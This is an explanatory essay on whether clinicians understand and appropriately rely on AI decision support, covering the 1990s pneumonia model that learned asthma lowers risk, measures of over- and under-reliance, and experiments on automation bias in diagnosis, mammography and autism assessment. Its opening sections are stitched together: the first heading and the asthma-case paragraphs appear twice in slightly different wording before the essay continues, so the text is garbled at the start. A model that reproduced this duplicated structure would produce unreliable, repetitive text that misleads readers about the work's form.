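# Clinicians' understanding of AI outputs and the safe use of AI decision support

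## What does it mean for a clinician to understand an AI output?

AI decision support is software that uses a model fitted to past data to give a clinician an assessment or recommendation about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a reading of an image or advice on treatment. The clinician still makes the decision. This arrangement protects patients only if clinicians follow the output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Many regulators and researchers think clinicians must understand the output to do that, so they ask for transparency. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) calls transparency the most invoked safeguard for clinical AI. It is less clear what a clinician would have to understand, and a pneumonia model from the 1990s is a good place to start.

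### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model, and the most accurate was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

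The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Sending them home because a model had learned this pattern would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

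The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, but they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. (Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would have recommended against admitting them.) They used logistic regression instead, whose asthma weight they could change by hand.

Suppose the network had gone into use, and a doctor in an emergency department saw a low risk score for a patient with asthma, with nothing on the screen that looked wrong. She might catch the error if she knew that asthma had lowered the score and found this odd. She could also catch it without seeing how the model worked, if she knew that every patient in the training data had been in hospital, which the developers had documented. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification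 Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that a model trained on these data had really learned to predict a low risk of inpatient death. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, explained that using such a model to choose home treatment meant assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. This assumption is false for patients with asthma.

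Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that later accounts of the case missed this point. In their view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive without it. They fault the 2015 paper for patching the asthma weight instead of pointing out the broken assumption. I think the criticism is fair but limited.

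## What does it mean for a clinician to understand an AI output?

AI decision support is software that uses a model fitted to past data to give a clinician an assessment or recommendation about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a reading of an image or advice on treatment. The clinician still makes the decision, so the software protects patients only if clinicians follow its output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Many regulators and researchers hold that clinicians must understand the output to do that, and so they ask for transparency. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) calls transparency the most invoked safeguard for clinical AI. It is less clear what a clinician would have to understand.

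### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home to be treated safely there (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program generated readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

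The team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, according to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

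The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the neural network, but they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, and the network would have recommended against admitting them. They used logistic regression instead, whose asthma weight they could change by hand.

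Suppose the network had gone into use, and a doctor in an emergency department saw a low risk score for a patient with asthma. Nothing on the screen would look wrong. She might catch the error if she knew that asthma had lowered the score and found this odd. She could also catch it without seeing how the model worked, if she knew that every patient in the training data had been in hospital, which the developers had documented. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that a model trained on these data had learned to predict a low risk of inpatient death. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, stated that home treatment required assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have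 a very low one at home. This assumption does not hold for patients with asthma.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that later accounts of the case missed this point. On their reading, the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home without it. They fault the 2015 paper for patching the asthma weight instead of pointing out the broken assumption. The criticism is partly fair. Setting the asthma term to zero gives these patients an average risk, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the same edit as conservative, since their real risk may well be higher. Still, the readable rule identified a specific group of patients, which the written warning did not. Lasko and colleagues themselves credit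 the interpretable model with exposing the problem.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is the right one for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. The same output is dangerous for an emergency doctor to rely on.

### Three kinds of output

The pneumonia model produces a risk score. Scores like this often reach clinicians as alerts. Software calculates the score from the patient's record and, if it passes a threshold, shows a message such as "Sepsis risk 0.7: begin screening". Other AI tools read images, and researchers have studied these most. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and classed 88 as diagnostic interpretation, including work in which AI helped trainee doctors find hip fractures on X-rays. A typical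 output would be a box around part of the hip with the label "fracture". Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, answer in prose. A doctor who types in a case summary might get the reply, "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Consider CT angiography."

Clinicians can check some of these outputs more directly than others. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge for herself. A predicted risk of death cannot be checked this way because it concerns something that has not happened yet. The LLM's answer usually comes with reasons, which a doctor can check against her medical knowledge, but even medically sound reasons may not be what produced the answer.

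### Four things a clinician might understand

The word "transparency" is too broad to be useful here. Bjelogrlic and colleagues list data provenance, model interpretability, traceability, communication of uncertainty and disclosure of limitations among its meanings. In their workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students and other staff, 13 of 29 respondents had never encountered the concept of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. "Understanding" is similarly broad. It can mean knowing what the output states, why the system gave it for this patient, how developers built and tested the system and on whom, or when it tends to fail.

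Take what the output states. A clinician sees 0.7. In the additive model that Caruana and colleagues built on the old pneumonia data, each finding contributes points, the software adds the points to a baseline to get a total *s*, and it converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 10%. If 0.7 is the final probability, the patient's predicted risk of death is 70%. If it is the total *s*, the risk is 67%. If it is one finding's contribution, it doubles the odds, which raises an average patient's risk from 10% to about 18%. The clinician also needs to know which event the probability refers to. Cooper and colleagues counted only deaths that occurred in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who went home and died the next morning was a survivor in their data. An explanation of which findings raised the score would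 not reveal this, so the clinician needs documentation that defines the outcome.

An explanation is information shown with an output that is meant to give the reasons why the system produced that output for that patient. Caruana and colleagues built a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, and it gave two patients almost the same probability, about 0.93. The largest contributions to the prediction came from a long run of recent hospital stays for one patient, and from chemotherapy and immunosuppressant drugs for the other, which suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment. A doctor would presumably plan differently for these two patients, but she would not know to do so from the score alone.

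In an additive model, the list of contributions is the calculation itself. A neural network needs a separate method to produce such a list, and the list may misdescribe the network. Even a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what determined the output, describes the model and not the disease. Caruana and colleagues caution that their graphs are based on correlation and would change if someone added or removed a feature. In the asthma example, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the model were retrained with an added feature closely correlated with asthma, it would probably show asthma raising the risk.

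Clinicians have to learn how developers built and tested a system from its documentation, which for the pneumonia model contains several surprises. The data covered 14,199 adults discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988, and excluded people with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital in the previous week. For each finding, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours of the stay, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient has only what she can measure on arrival. The database also recorded missing values as normal, which Caruana and colleagues noticed from the odd shape of the heart-rate graph, where 91% of patients had a rate of zero. A view of the whole model can therefore expose a fault in the data, but an explanation of one patient's score would be unlikely to, so the clinician again depends on documentation.

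It is harder to know when a system tends to fail. Documentation can list groups of patients for whom the developers found weak results, but it cannot cover a hospital where nobody has tried the system. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model that does well at its original site can be close to random at another, because hospitals differ in their patients, the tests they order and how they define a disease. They count the same hospital some years later as a new site. Clinicians at a new site therefore have to rely on local testing and experience, and they learn slowly from experience when errors are rare. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, seven of the eight models could pick out the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, and at most two of those died. A clinician who followed such advice would see a couple of hundred correct outputs for each wrong one, and would come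 to trust the model long before she knew when it fails.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

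Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For a clinician, trust is her attitude towards a system, and reliance is whether she follows, partly follows or overrides its output. She can trust a tool without relying on it, for example because she has no time to use it. Research on clinical AI has more often measured the attitude. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-reports.

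Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means overriding or ignoring a correct one. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to make an error of commission, such as sending the asthma patient home because the score is low, or an error of omission, such as overlooking sepsis because no alert appeared.

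Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well trust matches a system's ability. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. They also call for resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in ability. The asthma case shows why resolution is needed. A doctor whose trust exactly matched the model's average accuracy would still follow it for the asthma patient, because the model is accurate enough on average to justify following it. She needs to trust it less for this patient than for others.

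Lee and See also complicate the demand for understanding. They argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Trust then takes the place of full understanding, and whether it is well founded depends on what people know about the automation's purpose, process and performance.

### The claim

The case for making clinicians understand AI outputs rests on three claims. Understanding lets clinicians detect errors, detecting errors leads them to rely on the AI appropriately, and appropriate reliance makes adoption safe. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

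Understanding an AI output may not reveal its errors. Caruana and colleagues could inspect every term of their pneumonia model, and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause as with asthma, but said that only further investigation could confirm it. They also could not tell whether a jump in risk around age 86 came from doctors treating the very old differently or from a quirk of the model. If the people who built a readable model cannot always tell which of its patterns are mistakes, a clinician with one patient and a few minutes will sometimes miss them too.

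A clinician who detects an error in a model may still rely on it too much or too little. A doctor who spots the asthma error could follow the score anyway because the ward is full, or she could overreact and stop using the model for all patients.

Researchers have done the least testing of the last step, whether clinicians' correct handling of AI outputs improves patients' health. Patients might be no better off even if clinicians handle every output correctly, for instance if alerts draw attention away from sicker people. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of AI in treatment decisions and planning, only four of which judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues already regarded high predictive accuracy as probably necessary but certainly not enough. They outlined a trial that would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the pneumonia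 aid and compare deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home.

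## How can one tell whether a clinician relies on AI appropriately?

Suppose a radiologist correctly reports a fracture on a hip X-ray where the AI has marked one. She may have relied on the AI, or she may have seen the fracture before she noticed the mark. To find out which, researchers need a case with a known diagnosis and a record of her judgment before the AI's advice appeared.

### The three-step experiment

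In the standard experiment, a clinician studies a case and records her own answer. She then sees the AI's advice, which the researchers know is wrong in some cases. Finally, she keeps or changes her answer. The design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this kind of design. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, for tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or approving loans, so their results apply only loosely to doctors.

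If a question has two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture, each case ends in one of eight ways. The counts below are invented and describe a group of clinicians who judge 1,000 cases with an AI that is right in 900 of them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 800 | The advice confirmed a right answer |
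| right | right | wrong | 0 | The clinician dropped a right answer that the advice supported |
| wrong | right | right | 55 | The clinician accepted a correction |
| wrong | right | wrong | 45 | The clinician rejected a correction |
| right | wrong | right | 40 | The clinician resisted wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 10 | The clinician gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | The clinician found the right answer after all |
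| wrong | wrong | wrong | 50 | The advice confirmed a wrong answer |

The simplest way to score this table is to ignore the first column. Clinicians give a wrong answer in 60 of the 100 cases with wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 60%. They give a wrong answer in 45 of the 900 cases with right advice, an under-reliance rate of 5%. By this count, the clinicians' main weakness is believing the AI too readily.

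The first column shows that in 50 of those 60 cases the clinician had already made the same mistake before she saw any advice. Wrong advice could have led her away from a right answer in 50 cases, and it did so in 10 (20%). Right advice could have corrected her in 100 cases, and she rejected it in 45 (45%). By these rates, under-reliance looks like the bigger problem. A hospital that went by the simple count would train its staff to be more suspicious of the advice, when they may need to accept it more often. An experiment can produce only the simple count unless it records clinicians' answers before they see the advice.

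Published rates of over-reliance are therefore hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that scored final answers in the simple way and ten that took account of first answers. The over-reliance formula in their own list divides the 10 misled cases by all 150 cases in which the advice differed from the first answer, which gives 7%. The same behaviour can thus be reported as an over-reliance rate of 60%, 20% or 7%.

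The table also works only for outputs that are plainly right or wrong. A predicted 70% risk of death is not wrong just because the patient lived, so researchers who study risk scores have to judge the decision that followed. Prose answers are also hard to classify, because a doctor can follow them in part. If she accepts an LLM's diagnosis but ignores the scan it recommends, none of the eight rows covers her case. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed these measures mainly for advice that people either accept or reject.

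### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the count that uses first answers into a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of available corrections that the person accepts:

RAIR = cases where the first answer was wrong, the advice right and the final answer right ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

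Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that survive wrong advice:

RSR = cases where the first answer was right, the advice wrong and the final answer right ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

For the clinicians in the table, RAIR is 55/100, or 55%, and RSR is 40/50, or 80%. Both measures leave out the 850 cases in which the advice matched the clinician's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on her own judgment. A perfect score would be 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it in practice, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

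Neither RAIR nor RSR says much on its own. A clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who never changes her mind has the reverse. Interventions can also raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The margins of error were wide, but a combined score could have hidden this trade-off.

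Asking for a first answer changes the task, because a doctor who has just committed herself may cling to her answer. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and without explanations they accepted only 30% of the AI's corrections. The researchers suspect that this was partly because people had answered first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together, since many real decisions happen that way. A sepsis alert, for example, can reach a doctor who has not yet thought about sepsis. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people classified everyday photographs. Participants who had to answer first followed the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate, than those who saw the advice at once.

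Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answer from how people judged the same cases without AI, but this too is an approximation. For now, the design that most clearly shows why a final answer was right or wrong may also alter the behaviour it measures.

### When do clinicians improve on the AI?

A hospital will want to know whether its clinicians and the AI do better together than either would alone. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of final answers that are right when the AI is right, and *q* the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Then:

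final accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

In the table, *a* is 0.90, *p* is 855/900 or 0.95, and *q* is 40/100 or 0.40. With the AI, the clinicians gave 855 correct final answers when the advice was right and 40 when it was wrong, for a total of 895. They got 850 right on their own, so the AI helped them. But the AI alone got 900 right, so five more patients would have had a correct answer if the clinicians had always followed it.

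The clinicians add accuracy to the AI only if a·p + (1 − a)·q is greater than *a*, which rearranges to:

(1 − a)·q > a·(1 − p)

The left side is the share of all cases in which clinicians correct an AI error, here 40 in 1,000. The right side is the share in which they replace a correct output with a wrong answer, here 45 in 1,000. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues prove the equivalent result that people outperform the AI only when their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones.

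This test is hard to pass when the AI is good. The clinicians in the example are far from guessing, since they override 40% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones. They still do worse than the AI alone, because right outputs are nine times as common. If the AI were 99% accurate and they still caught 40% of its errors, they could override only about one correct output in 250 before doing worse than the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that when an AI is 90% accurate, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will always do worse than the AI, because they override more than 20 outputs in every 100 and at most 10 of those can be wrong.

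Final accuracy is also an incomplete measure. It counts a missed fracture and a needless scan as equal errors, though a doctor would not. It also doesn't show how people reached the result. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time, and users whose final accuracy is 50%. Two new displays each raise this to 60%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. With one display, users follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and every override they make is a mistake.

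Luck also affects the results of small experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who follows seven out of ten outputs from a 70% accurate AI, still has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

### Trust scores and agreement rates

How much clinicians say they trust a system only loosely predicts how they behave. Most of the trust studies in the review by Strong and colleagues relied on asking, which is much easier than observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so (r = 0.425).

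Trust scores can also stay still while reliance moves. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, and RSR did not change significantly. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from a law school admission test with different kinds of AI support. Final accuracy ran from 47.0% to 72.5%, yet trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. (With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the most accurate group did give the highest ratings.)

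Even if the correlation were stronger, the questionnaire would not show whether a clinician relies on AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its corrections but also resisted its wrong advice less often. A rise in trust can therefore be good or bad, and the score does not show which.

Confidence ratings have a similar defect. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles, asking for an answer and a confidence rating at three points: before any advice, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have credited the explanation, rather than the answer, with improving performance.

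Agreement rates at least record behaviour, but they don't separate good reliance from bad. The clinicians in the table end up agreeing with the AI in 915 of 1,000 cases, close to the 900 in which a perfect clinician would agree. But in 850 of those 915 cases they held the same view before they saw the advice, and 45 of the 85 outputs they overrode were correct. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer is not enough either, because the count combines helpful and harmful switches. These clinicians switch in 65 of the 150 cases of disagreement, and 55 of the switches help while 10 do harm. A hospital that logs only whether doctors accepted each output can calculate only the agreement rate.

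Studies should report results separately for right and wrong advice, because a combined score can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study detected no difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow all of it a little more will raise a combined score, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

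### The share of wrong advice

Experimenters usually set the AI's error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The program that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they picked the 16 reviews that each participant saw so that it was wrong on eight. In their comparisons of different kinds of support, Cohen and colleagues chose items so that four in every ten answers were wrong. Experimenters raise the error rate because 16 reviews at 86% accuracy would contain only about two errors, too few to show how a person handles them.

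How often the AI is wrong in an experiment has a large effect on whether clinicians seem to improve on it. If the clinicians from the table, with *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.40, use an AI that is right half the time, their final accuracy is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points above the AI's. With the same *p* and *q*, they beat a 60% accurate AI by 13 points but fall half a point short of the original 90% accurate AI. An experiment in which the AI is often wrong can therefore make human oversight look valuable when the same oversight would lower accuracy on the ward.

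A reader can correct for this by taking *p* and *q* from the experiment and putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula. The correction assumes that clinicians would behave the same way if errors were rare, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on poor automation. A doctor whose system errs once in fifty cases has less reason to stay alert than a participant who sees a wrong answer in every second case, so she will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the experiment suggests.

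## What happens when clinicians trust a wrong output?

In almost every experiment on wrong AI advice, clinicians who received it made more mistakes than those who received correct AI advice. It is less clear how much of this harm is specific to AI and which clinicians can resist wrong advice.

### A trial with doctors trained to use AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025 to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT-4o. They described the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, so they should have been fairly safe from wrong advice if training protects against it.

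Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or written descriptions of patients. For each vignette, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

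Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those given error-free advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

The effect of a single piece of wrong advice was probably larger than this, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the averages cover all six vignettes, and the two groups did equally well where both had sound advice, the second group's average of 76.1% means it named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the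 trial.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but it does not show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### Would any wrong information do this?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information lowers diagnostic accuracy. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note will also diagnose less accurately, but we would not call that automation bias.

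The trial cannot answer these questions, because all its participants had access to advice from ChatGPT. Answering them would take another group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If that group did just as badly, the results would reflect how doctors take advice in general. If it did better, something about the AI made the doctors less careful. A group with no advice would also help. The comparison group had correct recommendations to draw on, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

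Sánchez describes an experiment by other researchers that comes close to the missing comparison. Physicians saw the same incorrect advice attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. But the source of advice sometimes matters. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In two of those studies, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a human.

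The objection therefore looks right about the cause, but the result is still almost as worrying. A faulty system can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask her. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy, because if the weakness lies in how doctors weigh advice from anyone, a course on how LLMs work may not fix it.

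### The imaging experiments

Radiologists and dermatologists had shown the same weakness earlier. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. The supposed AI suggested the right category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

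The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly. The group sizes come from the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

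The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. But even the radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestions were wrong.

These figures are too extreme to apply to a screening clinic. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Such frequent errors could also have made the radiologists more alert than usual. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be very susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often such suggestions would mislead them in practice.

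Jackson and colleagues list *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) among the studies in which misleading AI advice made clinicians perform worse. Clinicians in that study were also more likely to switch to the AI's diagnosis when they were unsure of their first one.

In the review by Jackson and colleagues, wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, including one in which Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models. But clinicians followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones, rated them as less useful, and reported less confidence after seeing them in most of the studies that measured it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI.

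### Errors on hard cases

When researchers plant errors, they choose which cases to put them in. A real system's errors may fall on cases that clinicians also find difficult, so a drop in accuracy on those cases could come from their difficulty rather than from the wrong output.

In a small study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviours that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. They decided correctly in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

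The authors regard this gap as characteristic of automation bias, but the evidence is limited. The 40.0% is four correct decisions out of ten, and the overall difference between right and wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. The software got two cases wrong, including that of a child the researchers called River. Two of six participants judged River's case correctly with the software, and three of six did without it. The groups differ by only one decision, and the case was evidently hard even without the software.

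In River's case, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that River had autism. The software suggested that River did not, and four of the six participants who used it still came to the wrong decision. Participants felt about as sure of their decisions when the software was wrong as when it was right.

The earlier distinction between being misled and making the same mistake unaided therefore matters, but some researchers ignore it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents read breast images, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although a resident might have given that answer without help.

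### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Doctors might recover from a few early mistakes if they learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this under conditions that should have made learning easy. In the study, 105 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time, half labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

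The labels were unrelated to the drug's effectiveness. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 for everyone on a scale from 0 to 100.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. They also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though the outcomes of the 60 patients had contradicted it.

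Following the labels made the error harder to notice. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. A physician who looked only at how many patients in each group got better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other, and nothing in the AI's output prompted her to do so.

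A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seven in ten patients recovered whether they received it or not, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest. They had treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, so they saw roughly 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second. They could have discovered that the drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the "highly sensitive" group usually included just six or seven untreated patients.

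The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to go on, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may be sensible in that position, but argue that the physicians' final ratings should at least have reflected the recoveries they had seen. In an earlier version of the experiment, ordinary internet users made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not presented as the work of an AI. This again suggests a general weakness in how people learn from labels and outcomes, which medical training did not remove.

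The result is relevant to the hope that clinicians will learn a system's weaknesses by using it. On a ward, outcomes come later than they did in this experiment, vary between patients for many other reasons, and sometimes never reach the doctor who made the decision.

### How wrong advice takes hold

One way a wrong output can mislead clinicians is anchoring, in which a person starts from a suggested answer and adjusts it too little. A radiologist who would have called a mammogram benign may see the AI suggest a suspicious category and settle somewhere in between. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers moved further towards a wrongly high category than the two more experienced groups.

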